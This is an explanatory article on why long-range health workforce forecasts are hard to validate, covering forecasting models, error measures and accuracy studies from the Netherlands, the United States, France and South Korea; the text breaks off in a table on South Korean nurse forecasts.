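# Why long-range health workforce forecasts are hard to validate

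## What is a health workforce forecast, and why must it look so far ahead?

A health workforce forecast estimates how many doctors, nurses or other health workers a country will have in a future year and, in most cases, how many it will need. Governments use these forecasts to decide how many people to train. Most cover ten to fifteen years or more, and planners seldom compare them with what happened. The comparison is also difficult because nobody can directly observe how many workers a health system needed, events such as pandemics intervene, and a forecast of shortage may lead a government to train enough people to prevent it.

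England is facing the decision now. NHS England, the national body in charge of the English health service, announced in *Record recruitment and reform to boost patient care* (2023) that it would double medical school places to 15,000 by 2031, citing a forecast that the staff gap could grow to 360,000 by 2037 without action. The Health Foundation, a British health charity, gives the range as 260,000 to 360,000 and the modelling period as 15 years. The next government's 10 Year Health Plan provides for fewer NHS staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan projected, as Wonkhe's *How Labour’s 10 year health plan for England joins up* reports, which leaves universities without a settled number of places to prepare for. A new ten-year workforce plan is due in the new year, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026).

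Ministers must estimate how many doctors a country will need years in advance because training takes so long. In the United States it takes ten to fifteen years, according to *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing* (Forte, 2023): four years of undergraduate study, three or four of medical school, and three to seven of residency and fellowship, the supervised practice in which a doctor learns a specialty. If the existing schools are full, a new one takes a further five to ten years to develop and build, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Registered nurses need only two to four years of training. *Ten years of health workforce planning in the Netherlands* (Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden, 2012) reports that Dutch doctors take nine years from the start of medical school to become general practitioners (GPs) and twelve to become hospital specialists.

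To be useful, a forecast must look at least as far ahead as these lead times. A five-year forecast of Dutch GP numbers might be quite accurate, but nobody could use it to set medical school intake, since nearly every GP who will start work in those five years is already in training. For the same reason, *Pitfalls encountered while projecting the future Israeli anesthesiologist workforce* recommends forecasts for 7, 12 and 15 years ahead, to match the lengths of medical school and residency.

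### The terms, in one example

The Dutch GP forecast of 2009 is small enough to follow from beginning to end. It used data up to 2009, its *launch year*, to forecast 2019, its *target year*. Its *horizon*, the number of years between the two, was ten.

*Supply* means the health workers available, counted as people or as full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. In 2009 the Netherlands had 10,215 working GPs. The men worked 0.822 of a full-time post on average and the women 0.551, so they supplied about 7,290 FTE. For 2019 the modellers subtracted 3,126 GPs they expected to stop work, mostly because of age, and added 5,157 from training and from abroad. That gave 12,246 GPs, or 8,187 FTE. The headcount rises by 20% but FTE by only 12%, because the share of women rises from 40% to 57% and the modellers held each sex's average hours constant.

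Forecasters define an FTE in different ways. HRSA, the US Health Resources and Services Administration, counts 40 hours a week of any professional activity as one FTE. Most American physicians work longer than that, so its FTE supply is larger than the number of physicians. *Simulating future supply of and requirements for human resources for health*, a study of high-income countries, counts only patient care, so 10,000 nurses, of whom 80% see patients and work 60% of full-time hours on average, come to 4,800 FTE.

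*Demand* is the number of workers required to deliver the care that patients and payers would buy or use at given prices. No register records it, so the Dutch planners asked experts to estimate it. The experts looked at waiting lists and vacancies but relied mainly on their own experience, and they judged that demand in 2009 was 1% above supply, at about 7,365 FTE. This 1% is the *starting-year assumption*, the modeller's decision about how large the gap already is when the forecast begins. Population growth and ageing would then raise demand by 6.0%, to 7,807 FTE in 2019. *Need* is the number of workers required to reach a chosen standard of health or care, whether or not anyone pays for it. A Dutch estimate of need would include GPs for people who ought to see a doctor but do not.

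The *gap* is projected demand (or need) minus projected supply, so a positive gap is a shortage and a negative gap is a surplus. (HRSA subtracts demand from supply, so its shortages are negative.) For Dutch GPs in 2019, the gap is 7,807 minus 8,187, or −380 FTE, which is a surplus.

A forecast takes its rates and trends from a span of past data called the *base period*, and the choice of span affects the result. After specialised GP training began in the Netherlands in 1974, a quarter of those who completed it did not start work as GPs. The share who did start rose after 1987, when the government lengthened the training and changed the admission procedure. A modeller who averages over the whole period will therefore expect fewer GPs from each class than one who uses only data from 1987 onwards.

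The Dutch modellers calculated the surplus of 380 by assuming that only the size and age of the population would change demand. They also ran versions in which expert groups estimated other influences. Supply is 8,187 FTE in every row below, and the last column shows the yearly intake into GP training that would close the gap. The intake at the time was 614.

| What changes demand | Demand in 2019 (FTE) | Gap (FTE) | Yearly intake |
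|---|---|---|---|
| Population only | 7,807 | −380 | 476 |
| Also disease patterns, patients' expectations, technology, efficiency, and tasks moving between professions of the same level | 9,056 | +869 | 929 |
| Also tasks moving from GPs to nurse practitioners and others | 8,512 | +325 | 732 |

The same launch year and supply calculation therefore support either cutting training or increasing it by half, depending entirely on what a group of experts expects of demand. Each row is a *projection*, a statement of what will happen if stated assumptions hold. A *forecast* is any published figure about a future workforce, including projections. The distinction matters when someone checks the figures later, because a forecaster whose projection missed can reply that an assumption failed and the projection was sound.

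### Four ways to set the required number

Forecasters disagree about what "required" should mean. Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur (2009), in *Physician supply forecast*, reviewed the literature for the Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre and found four approaches.

In the *supply projection* approach, the forecaster assumes that the present number of physicians per head of population is adequate and calculates how many entrants are needed to maintain it as doctors age, retire and change their hours. The calculation takes little account of patients. Roberfroid and colleagues list accuracy at ten to fifteen years as a strength of this approach, but put a question mark after it. Its weakness is that a country with too few doctors will plan for the shortage to continue.

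In the *demand-based* approach, forecasters calculate how much care each age and sex group uses today, apply those rates to the future population, and convert the total into the number of physicians needed. The Dutch model uses this approach. It can account for new drugs or surgical techniques, but it carries forward current patterns of use, including unnecessary care, and leaves out the needs of patients who now go without care.

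A *needs-based* forecast starts with illness. Australian planners, for example, assumed that one radiation oncologist was enough for 250 new patients a year. They multiplied the number of new cancer cases by the share that should receive radiotherapy, then divided by 250 to get the number of specialists needed. In the United States, the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee took this approach for every specialty around 1980, with panels of professionals adjusting the epidemiological data. The approach can expose unmet need, but it requires detailed knowledge of which treatments work for which conditions, and it assumes that patients will receive care in proportion to their need.

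*Benchmarking* takes its staffing standard from a real region or health plan that manages with few physicians and no measured harm to patients. American forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s often used health maintenance organisations, which provide care to enrolled members for a fixed fee. The comparison holds only if the benchmark population is similar to the one being forecast, or if the forecaster can adjust for the differences.

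The choice of method can determine whether a country appears to have too many or too few health workers, even when no forecasting is involved. Roberfroid and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and colleagues, who estimated how many ear, nose and throat specialists the United States required in 1994, a year whose population, illnesses and doctors were already on record. The needs-based method gave 6,611 and the demand-based method 8,860. The country had 7,006, which was about 400 too many by the first method and more than 1,800 too few by the second.

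### How a stock-and-flow model produces a figure

Most forecasts of supply come from a *stock-and-flow model*, in which the modeller takes the present workforce, adds entrants and subtracts leavers year by year. In its simplest form it is one equation:

S(t+1) = S(t) × (1 − q) + E

S(t) is the number of doctors in year t, q is the share who leave during the year through retirement, death, emigration or a change of career, and E is the number who enter. If there are 10,000 doctors, 400 enter each year and 3% leave, then 300 leave in the first year and the total rises to 10,100. In the second year 303 leave and the total rises to 10,197. Growth slows because more doctors leave each year as the total rises, while the number entering stays the same. After 15 years there are about 11,220 doctors.

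If 4% leave each year instead, 400 doctors leave and 400 join every year, so there are still 10,000 doctors in year 15. Raising the exit rate by one percentage point lowers the year-15 total by 11%.

The effect on the gap between supply and demand is much larger. Suppose demand equals supply at the start and grows by 15% over the period, to 11,500. The shortage in year 15 is about 280 doctors at the lower exit rate and 1,500 at the higher one. Because the gap is a small difference between two large numbers, a modest error in either can make it several times larger or turn a shortage into a surplus.

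The same arithmetic shows why planners want a long warning. To make up for the higher exit rate, the country would need about 507 entrants a year instead of 400 if the increase began at once. But if extra students take ten years to train, they would join the workforce only in the last five of the fifteen years. The country would then need about 665 entrants in each of those five years, two-thirds more than the original 400.

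Real models divide the stock by age and sex, since a workforce with many sixty-year-olds will lose more people than a young one. They also need exit rates. For physicians, HRSA uses a 2022 survey in which 5,917 of them said when they expected to retire. Their answers suggested earlier retirement than those in the 2019 survey, so the exit rate can change between two editions of a forecast because of intentions that nobody has yet acted on.

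### How microsimulation differs

In a *microsimulation*, the modeller simulates individual patients and workers and adds them up. HRSA's documentation describes how it forecasts the American workforce this way. For supply, the modellers begin with one record per worker. Where a survey respondent represents 100 people in an occupation, they create 100 identical records, because each simulated person will have a separate career. They then add each year's new entrants and assign their characteristics at random. If 40% of recent entrants were men, for example, they draw a number between 0 and 1 for each new entrant and record a man if it is 0.4 or below. Equations fitted to survey data give each person a probability of leaving and an expected number of weekly hours, which the modellers divide by 40 to get FTE. Each year's final workforce is the next year's starting point. This is still a stock-and-flow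 model, but with a probability for each person in place of the single q.

The demand side has three parts, which HRSA (2025) describes for physicians. The modellers construct a representative population for every county in each year from 2023 to 2038. They use equations to predict how much care each simulated person will use. They then convert that care into the number of physicians needed using a staffing ratio, national use in 2023 divided by the number of full-time-equivalent physicians that year. The ratio contains the *productivity assumption*, the amount of care one worker is assumed to deliver.

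The last step has a consequence that the detail of the model can hide. Where HRSA assumes that demand equalled supply in 2023, forecast demand comes out as the 2023 workforce multiplied by the growth in expected use:

D(t) = S(2023) × U(t) / U(2023)

Here D is demand, S is supply and U is the use of care. The simulated patients affect only the growth factor, U(t)/U(2023), while the starting level of demand comes from the number of physicians working in 2023. HRSA makes exceptions where it can estimate an existing shortfall, such as 28% for vascular surgeons and 12% for rheumatologists. For most other specialties, the forecast starts with no gap between supply and demand.

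### Who makes the forecasts

National agencies, professional associations and research institutes all publish forecasts, often for the same workforce. HRSA's *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects a shortage of 141,160 FTE physicians in 2038. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) reports that an earlier edition projected a shortage of 187,130 for 2037, while the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools, projected between 13,500 and 86,000 for 2036. RAND, a research institute, has since built a model with the AAMC, which Tomoaia-Cotisel, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Modeling Physician Workforce Supply, Demand, and Need Using System Dynamics*. System dynamics adds feedback to stock and flow, so conditions in one year can alter the flows in later years. In Britain, *Estimating the future UK consultant physician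 workforce* (Srinivasa, Lovibond and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author from the Royal College of Physicians, models the number of senior hospital doctors for 25 years from 2023.

Some of these bodies have a stake in the result. In the Netherlands, the medical professions, training institutes and health insurers together founded the committee that runs the forecasts, and they also supply the experts who estimate future demand. According to Van Greuningen and colleagues, insurers tend to favor some oversupply of specialists because competition may lower prices, while professional bodies tend to prefer fewer specialists and educators tend to want stable student numbers. Including all three groups is a sensible safeguard against bias, but it makes the forecast partly a product of negotiation.

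Many forecasters warn against reading their figures as predictions. HRSA's *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* offers alternative scenarios, such as 10% more graduates or retirement two years earlier, but its guide states that these are not "likely to occur" scenarios. George Zangaro, then director of the HRSA centre that produces the forecasts, advised users to focus less on the projected numbers than on the factors behind them (Zangaro (2015), in *Understanding & Using HRSA’s New Nursing Supply & Demand Model*). That is reasonable advice for a researcher, but a minister deciding how many places to fund needs a number. Few published models include a comparison of earlier forecasts with real outcomes, which the minister would need to judge how far to trust that number. Roberfroid and colleagues found that forecasters rarely assessed even the uncertainty in their own assumptions.

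## How is the error of a long-range forecast measured?

An analyst who checks an old forecast usually starts with the *percentage error*, the difference between the forecast and the outcome as a share of the outcome:

percentage error = 100 × (F − A) / A

The error is the forecast minus the actual number, as a percentage of the actual number. If a planner forecast 900 doctors and the country has 1,000, the error is −10%, with the minus sign showing that the forecast was too low. Some analysts subtract in the opposite order. Jeong (2024), in *Forecast accuracy of demand for registered nurses and its determinants in South Korea*, uses a plus sign for forecasts that were too low.

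There are two common ways to average the percentage errors of a set of forecasts. The *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE) ignores the direction of the errors. The *mean percentage error* (MPE) keeps their signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel and the average measures *bias*, the tendency to forecast too high or too low.

MAPE = (100 / n) × sum of |F − A| / A

MPE = (100 / n) × sum of (F − A) / A

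Here are three invented forecasts for one country:

| Staff | Forecast | Actual | Error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives | 150 | 100 | +50 | +50% |
| Doctors | 900 | 1,000 | −100 | −10% |
| Nurses | 3,600 | 4,000 | −400 | −10% |
| All | 4,650 | 5,100 | −450 | −9% |

The MAPE is (50 + 10 + 10) / 3, or 23%. The MPE is (50 − 10 − 10) / 3, or +10%. Judged by the MPE, the planner forecast too many staff, but the forecast total was 450 too low. The two differ because each profession counts equally in the average, so forecasting 50 midwives too many outweighs forecasting 400 nurses too few.

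An analyst can avoid this by dividing the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the outcomes. That gives 550 / 5,100, or 11%, less than half the MAPE. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen, in their textbook chapter *Error measures*, call this the weighted MAPE. The plain MAPE measures the error for a typical profession, and the weighted MAPE measures the total absolute error relative to the whole workforce. Published studies use the name MAPE for both. Jeong averages the ratios, while Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2013), in *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections*, divide one sum by the other. The two measures differ little when all the outcomes are of similar size, as the yearly totals of Dutch GPs are.

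Percentage errors are also lopsided. A forecast can't go below zero workers, so one that is too low can be off by at most 100%, but one that is too high has no limit. Forecasting 300 when the outcome is 100 is an error of 200%, while forecasting 100 when the outcome is 300 is an error of 67%. Armstrong and Collopy list this as a disadvantage of the MAPE in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (1992). Kolassa and colleagues show the effect with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. A modeller who picks the method with the lowest MAPE may therefore pick one that forecasts too few staff. The risk is greatest for small specialties, whose numbers can double or halve, and slight for national totals.

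### Level, growth or gap

The measured error also depends on whether the analyst scores the level of the workforce or its growth. Suppose a country has 100 staff, a planner forecasts 125, and the number rises to 150. The forecast level is 17% too low (25 / 150), while the forecast growth, 25 instead of 50, is 50% too low.

The difference is just as large in real forecasts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) forecasts employment in every occupation and later publishes its errors. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Rosenthal, Fullerton and colleagues, 1997) gives these figures for the BLS forecast based on 1984 data. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

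| | 1984 | Forecast for 1995 | Actual 1995 | Error in level | Error in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 487,000 | 600,000 | 548,000 | +9% | +85% |
| Registered nurses | 1,326,000 | 1,758,000 | 1,937,000 | −9% | −29% |

BLS forecast the total number of workers equally well for physicians and nurses. But its forecast of growth was nearly twice the actual increase for physicians and about 70% of the actual increase for nurses. Growth is more relevant to planners, because training places change the workforce only by adding to it.

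No accepted standard exists for how large an error may be. Rosenthal suggests that users ask whether they would have decided differently with a perfect forecast. If not, the forecast was accurate enough for them.

The error in a forecast of the gap between supply and demand is even harder to measure. Suppose demand in the invented country rises to 160, as the planner forecast, but supply reaches 150 instead of the forecast 125. The planner expected a shortage of 35 and the real shortage is 10, so the forecast of the gap is off by 250%, although the forecast of supply is off by only 17%. If demand had risen to 150, the real gap would be zero and the percentage error could not be calculated. Errors can also cancel. A planner who forecast a demand of 135 and a supply of 125 would be 25 too low on both, but exactly right about the shortage of 10. It is therefore better to state the error in the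 gap as a number of staff, alongside the errors in supply and demand.

### Skill against a simple rule

A 9% error may be good or bad, depending on how hard the number was to forecast. Armstrong (2001) argues in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* that analysts must test a method against reasonable alternatives. The usual alternative is a *naive benchmark*, a simple rule that needs no model. A forecaster has *skill* if their forecast is closer to the outcome than the benchmark.

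The simplest forecast is that nothing changes. In the example where 100 staff become 150, this forecast is 100 and misses by 50, while the planner's forecast of 125 misses by 25, or half as much. The ratio of the planner's error to the no-change error always equals the error in growth, because both divide the planner's error by the actual change. An error in growth of more than 100% therefore means that the forecaster did worse than someone who assumed no change. At 85% for physicians, BLS did only slightly better than a forecast of no additional doctors in eleven years. For nurses, its error was about 70% smaller than that of a no-change forecast.

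When a workforce is growing steadily, a forecast of no change is too easy to beat. BLS uses harder benchmarks, described in its *Methods of Projections Evaluation*. For industries, it extends a straight line through the previous ten years. For occupations, it assumes that each keeps its share of total employment. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* compares the 2014 to 2024 forecast with this constant-share rule. Across all detailed occupations, the errors in the forecast shares add up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the constant-share rule, so the BLS total was 7% lower. BLS was closer for 475 of 820 occupations. It did much better for healthcare practitioners, the group that contains doctors and nurses, with an error of 0.04 points against 0.55. For healthcare support, which includes nursing assistants, the constant-share rule did better, with an error of 0.02 points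 against 0.46 for BLS.

These scores compare shares, so they leave out errors in the total. BLS projected that occupations would grow by an average of 6.5% over the decade, but they grew by 12.9%.

A benchmark is useful even for a simple count of correct forecasts. BLS reports that it correctly projected whether an occupational group would grow or decline 86% of the time, which matches 19 of the 22 major groups. Four groups declined, so a forecast of growth for every group would have been right for 18.

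Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose building the benchmark into the error measure. They divide a forecast's average error by the average error of naive one-step-ahead forecasts on the past data. A result above 1 normally means that the forecast was worse than the naive ones. This comparison is unfair to long-range forecasts, because it measures a forecast for fifteen years ahead against naive forecasts for one year ahead. Kolassa and colleagues cite a study in which competitive methods scored 2.28 on yearly data. The benchmark for a fifteen-year forecast should also be a naive forecast for fifteen years ahead.

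### Ranges and probabilities

Some forecasters publish a range instead of a single number. If they give the range a probability, an analyst can check the *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside their ranges. Out of many 80% ranges, about 80% should contain the outcome. A single range shows very little, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges will miss one time in five.

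Health workforce forecasters seldom attach a probability to their ranges. Forte collected past forecasts of American physician supply in 2020 and found that in half of them the published range contained the later estimate. Half is the right share for 50% ranges but too low for 90% ranges, and the forecasters had not said which they meant. All the ranges were also for supply in 2020, so one unusual year could have made many of them miss together. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, the demographer Keyfitz (1982) criticized population forecasts for giving high and low variants without a probability. He argued that the variants add little to the middle one if users do not know whether the chance of landing between them is 50% or 99.9%.

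Coverage has another weakness, which is that a forecaster can achieve it by cheating. Kolassa and colleagues describe someone who publishes four enormous ranges and one tiny one and so gets four out of five right. To prevent this, statisticians use a score that also depends on the width of the range. The *interval score* for a range from l to u, when the outcome is y, is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the range)

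Here α is the probability that the forecaster left outside the range, 0.2 for an 80% range, so each unit of a miss costs ten points. Lower scores are better. Suppose three planners publish 80% ranges for a year in which the country turns out to have 150 staff:

| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 to 160 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 to 140 | 20 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 120 |
| 50 to 250 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

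The planner with the widest range does worst, even though the outcome fell inside that range. The interval score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters can expect their best score when they publish what they really believe. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends such rules for ranking forecasters.

Keilman (2020), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, applied scores of this kind to published population forecasts for France, the Netherlands and Norway. He knew of no earlier attempt to do this with real forecasts rather than data a modeller had held back. Two forecasts for Norway were too low from about 2005, mainly because immigration from eastern Europe rose after the European Union expanded. Keilman also compares two 80% ranges for the population of France, each about 46 years ahead. One is 25.7 million people wide, almost four times as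 wide as the other, at 6.9 million. Neither range can be checked against the actual population before 2050, the earlier of the two target years.

### Why errors grow with the horizon

Most of the growth in error comes from compounding. If a workforce grows by 2% a year instead of the forecast 1%, the two figures are 5% apart after 5 years, 10% after 10 and 16% after 15:

(1.02 / 1.01)^15 = 1.16

The calculation assumes that the forecaster is wrong in the same direction every year. If the yearly errors were independent, some would cancel, and a typical error of one percentage point a year would grow to only about 4% after 15 years (the square root of 15 is 3.9). Workforce errors tend to go in the same direction, because a forecaster who misjudges when doctors retire will usually misjudge it for many years.

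With a longer horizon, people who have not yet started work also make up more of the future workforce. In the earlier stock-and-flow example, with 10,000 doctors, 400 entrants a year and 3% leaving, 18% of the doctors working in year 5 were not yet working in the launch year. In year 15 the share is 44%. The forecaster has records of the doctors already working at launch, but can only estimate how many of the later entrants will qualify, stay and work full-time.

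Errors in the launch-year number don't build up over time as the others do. If the starting number is 5% too low and all the rates are correct, the forecast will still be about 5% too low in year 15. Launch-year errors matter most at short horizons, when the others are still small. The French forecast that Keilman scored started in 2003 from a population 467,000 below the current estimate for that year, an error of 0.8%. Ranges for the first few years are narrow, so even this small error put the outcome far outside them. When Keilman moved the range up by 467,000, one of his scores for 2005 improved from 49.6 to 5.2.

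Some parts of a forecast also lose accuracy faster than others. Alho and Keilman (2026), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Probabilistic Population Forecasts*, scored a forecast of Norway's population from 2003 to 2023. Migration was consistently harder to forecast than births or deaths, and beyond 20 years, birth forecasts appeared to lose accuracy much faster than death forecasts. Migration affects the supply of doctors at once, while births have little effect on it within 20 years.

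### Scoring old forecasts and testing today's model

Analysts obtain forecast errors in two ways. In *retrospective scoring*, they compare a published forecast with what happened, as in the BLS evaluations and Jeong's study. In a *backtest*, they run today's model from a past launch year, using the data available then, and compare the result with what happened. Van Greuningen and colleagues did this with the Dutch model.

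Retrospective scoring measures the error of the whole forecast, including errors from the forecaster's judgement and flaws in the data. It does not test the present model, which may be much better than the one that produced the old forecast. The analyst must also decide which of several published scenarios to score. BLS published high, moderate and low versions of its 1984–95 forecast, and Rosenthal and colleagues scored only the moderate one because hardly anyone had used the others.

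Definitions and survey methods can also change between the forecast and the year it predicts. Rosenthal and colleagues could not score an earlier BLS forecast for 1995 because it used a different classification of occupations. After a 1994 redesign, the survey that counts the American labour force recorded more older people as working or looking for work. This is partly why the BLS forecast of white men aged 65 to 69 in the labour force was about 40% too low.

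A backtest tests the current model and can produce many errors at once, but it leaves out part of the forecaster's task. Van Greuningen and colleagues gave their model the actual number of doctors who entered GP training, because earlier forecasts had influenced that number. Their errors therefore exclude any mistake in predicting the intake, and any mistake in predicting demand, since the test covers only supply. A backtest also benefits from hindsight, which is harder to remove. Someone who builds a model in 2012 knows that the share of women among Dutch GPs has risen and will include sex as a variable, which a modeller in 1985 might not have done. The error in a backtest is therefore probably smaller than the error the same team would have made at the time.

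### Can a projection be wrong?

Many forecasters reject this kind of scoring, arguing that they publish projections, which a failed assumption does not refute. The Cleveland Fed (2026), a regional bank of the US central banking system, makes a version of this argument about the BLS figures. BLS uses neutral assumptions, such as that demographic trends will continue, and does not design its projections to predict when a new technology will suddenly arrive.

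The best argument for this view is that no one can describe the future before it occurs. Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, explains that a statistical agency therefore cannot take responsibility for forecasting the future. It is responsible only for correctly working out the consequences of its assumptions, and anyone who treats the result as a forecast takes responsibility for doing so. Forte adds the practical reason that projections are valuable because policymakers can respond to them. The English projection of up to 360,000 missing staff by 2037 explicitly described what would happen without action. If the government trains enough staff and the gap never appears, it would be absurd to count the projection as wrong by 360,000.

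Keyfitz had already answered part of this argument in 1982. Agencies often did not state their assumptions, or stated them only in general terms, and they never published enough data for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. He judged the projections as forecasts because users treated them that way.

A forecast of the form "if A, then B" can be tested by putting in the A that actually occurred and checking whether B follows. Rosenthal and colleagues did this with the BLS forecasts. BLS projects employment in each industry, then multiplies it by a staffing pattern, the share of each occupation in that industry. Its 1995 forecast for roustabouts, who do manual work on oil and gas rigs, was about 190% too high. With actual industry employment and the projected staffing patterns, the error fell to 38%. Most of the original error therefore came from the forecast for the oil and gas industry,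 which a defender could call a failed assumption. The remaining 38% cannot be excused that way, because it persisted with the correct industry totals.

The same test can show that an explanation for an error is mistaken. BLS forecast too few teachers in adult and vocational education mostly because it misjudged how many the education industry would use. Expecting too few students, the natural explanation, mattered less, since substituting the actual industry totals left a larger error than substituting the actual staffing patterns.

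The test works only if the forecaster has said in advance which inputs are conditions and which are part of the claim. In a stock-and-flow model, an analyst who enters the actual numbers of entrants and leavers will get the actual workforce, because the model only adds and subtracts. A forecaster who may call any wrong input an assumption afterwards can never be wrong, but tells the planner nothing about the future. A supply forecast could sensibly treat the training intake as a condition, since the government sets it, and retirement rates and working hours as claims.

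A planner needs two measures of error. The first comes from rerunning the forecast with the actual conditions, and it shows how well the modeller understands the workforce. The second is the difference between the published number and the outcome, and it is the one that affects a minister who has already funded training places based on that number. Forecasters can warn of this second error in advance by attaching probabilities to their projections. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, 2004) shows that this is possible even for "what if" scenarios, where the forecaster fixes one condition and gives a range for the resulting outcome.

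## How accurate have past health workforce forecasts been?

Few researchers have compared health workforce forecasts with what happened later. Their studies cover different countries, professions and forecast horizons, and the reported average errors range from 2% to 115%. Much of that range comes from what each researcher chose to evaluate, so the errors are hard to interpret without knowing how they were calculated.

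### Dutch general practitioners

The Dutch backtest is the most systematic check. Van Greuningen and colleagues used data on the country's GPs from 1968 onwards to run the planners' current model from past starting years. For each year from 1998 to 2011, they made forecasts from 5, 10 and 15 years earlier. They made each forecast three times, using the rates at which GPs entered and left the workforce over the 5, 10 or 15 years before the starting year. This gave 126 forecasts, 14 for each combination of forecast length and base period. The table shows the MAPE for each combination.

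| Horizon | 5-year base period | 10-year base period | 15-year base period | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| 15 years | 9.0% | 12.4% | 14.9% | 12.1% |

The Netherlands had an average of 8,801 GPs in these years, so the errors range from 167 to 1,311 GPs. Almost 500 doctors started GP training each year, so the largest error equals about two and a half years of intake. Dutch planners normally use a 15-year base period and forecast 10 and 15 years ahead. The errors for those forecasts are 9.1% and 14.9%, the largest in their rows.

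The forecasts were too low in most years. Van Greuningen and colleagues attribute this mainly to bias. The model projected departures from the ages at which earlier GPs had left, but later GPs stayed longer. This also explains why short base periods did better, even though the researchers had assumed that a long one would be safer because it smooths out unusual years.

A steady drift in one rate would be enough to produce nearly the whole table. An average over a base period of b years describes the workforce in the middle of that period, b/2 years before launch. A forecast over h years applies this average to a period whose middle lies h/2 years after launch. The rate is therefore out of date by (b + h)/2 years on average, and the error builds up for h years:

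error is proportional to h × (b + h) / 2

This gives 25 with 5 years for both and 225, or nine times as much, with 15 years for both. In the backtest, the error rises about eightfold, from 1.9% to 14.9%. The rule is a simplification, but it suggests that the advantage of short base periods depends on exit rates drifting in one direction. If they had fluctuated around a stable average, the 15-year base period would probably have been more accurate.

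The errors were also smaller for more recent target years. Van Greuningen and colleagues suggest this is because the GP workforce changed more between the 1980s and the 1990s than in the decade after, and because a larger workforce gives steadier averages. The 14 target years share much of the same data, so they amount to far fewer than 14 independent tests.

The backtest was easier than a real forecast. It covered only supply and used the true training intake, which removes much of the difficulty at long horizons, when many of the GPs working in the target year joined after the forecast began. It also counted heads, so it could not detect errors in working hours. The three researchers, one of whom had helped design the model, had no original forecasts to score and did not compare the model with a naive benchmark.

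### Published headcount forecasts

Roberfroid and colleagues compared planners' published projections of physician numbers with later registers in France, Australia and Ontario, Canada. The French series is the most useful because it includes projections starting in four different years. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's headcounts.

| French launch year | Horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|
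| 1982 | 6 years | +9.7% |
| 1985 | 9 years | +4.9% |
| 1988 | 9 years | +4.0% |
| 1992 | 2 years | +0.4% |
| 1992 | 7 years | −2.1% |
| 1992 | 12 years | −7.4% |

Forecasts of physician numbers made in the 1980s were too high, and the 1992 forecast was too low. Lowering the 1992 forecast to correct for the earlier errors would have made it less accurate. The 1992 forecast was much further off on growth than on the total number of physicians. It projected an increase of about 10,500 physicians between 1994 and 2004, but the actual increase was about 26,900.

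An Australian forecast based on 2001 data was 3.5% too low after two years and about 7% too low after three. It overestimated retirement, the same kind of mistake as in the Dutch model. It also used random simulation to attach probabilities to its results, but this does not help if the simulated retirement rate is wrong. A ten-year forecast for Ontario predicted 418 ophthalmologists, plus or minus 10, but the province had 387.

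These are also errors in supply. Roberfroid and colleagues point out that nobody can directly check whether a forecast led to the right number of doctors. Even when a forecast proves correct, people may have since changed their minds about how many doctors are enough.

### South Korean nurses

Among these researchers, only Jeong has scored a large collection of published demand forecasts. Jeong searched Korean reports and articles and found 12 usable studies with launch years from 1991 to 2014. Each study contains several series of forecasts, one for every combination of assumptions. Jeong compared 105 series with the number of nurses employed in hospitals and clinics. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of the series averaged 34.8%, with a median of 20.3% and a range from 0.2% to 191.3%. Overestimates made up 58% of the total.

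The productivity assumption had the most influence on these errors. All 12 studies extrapolated the use of hospitals and clinics and then divided it by the amount of care one nurse delivers. For hospital inpatients, the calculation is in essence

nurses = inpatient days per year / (inpatients per nurse per day × workdays per year)

Researchers chose the number of inpatients per nurse in three ways. Some forecasts used current practice, about four to five and a half. Others used the standard in Korean medical law, 2.5. The rest used a patient classification system, which sorts patients by how much nursing they need and gave figures of about 1.5 to 2.1.

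Suppose a country has 50 million inpatient days a year and its nurses work 265 days. At five inpatients per nurse it needs about 37,700 nurses, at 2.5 it needs 75,500, and at 1.5 it needs 125,800. The forecaster has doubled or tripled the answer before making any statement about the future. The errors follow the same order:

| Productivity assumption | Series | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 75 | 16.9% |
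| Legal standard | 23 | 69.0% |
| Patient classification | 7 | 114.6% |

Jeong concludes that current practice is the most rational basis for forecasting demand. That is right if the forecast is meant to predict how many nurses hospitals will employ. But a forecast based on the legal standard estimates need, meaning how many nurses hospitals would employ if they all met the standard. When hospitals staff below it, the shortfall is counted as forecasting error. The 69% therefore partly measures how far Korean hospitals fell short of the standard. Employment is also only a proxy for demand.

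The Korean forecasts based on current practice showed a mixture of shortages and surpluses, while those based on the legal standard showed only shortages. Jeong suspects that the forecasts based on the legal standard supported the government's expansion of nursing school places.

The errors also seem to grow with the forecast horizon, but this result is much weaker than it looks. The last column below comes from counting the assumptions Jeong lists for each study.

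| Length of series | Series | MAPE | Series using current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 68 | 20.3% | 60 |
| 6–10 years | 14 | 58.5% | 8 |
| 11–15 years | 12 | 49.5% | 4 |
| 16–20 years | 11 | 78.4% | 3 |

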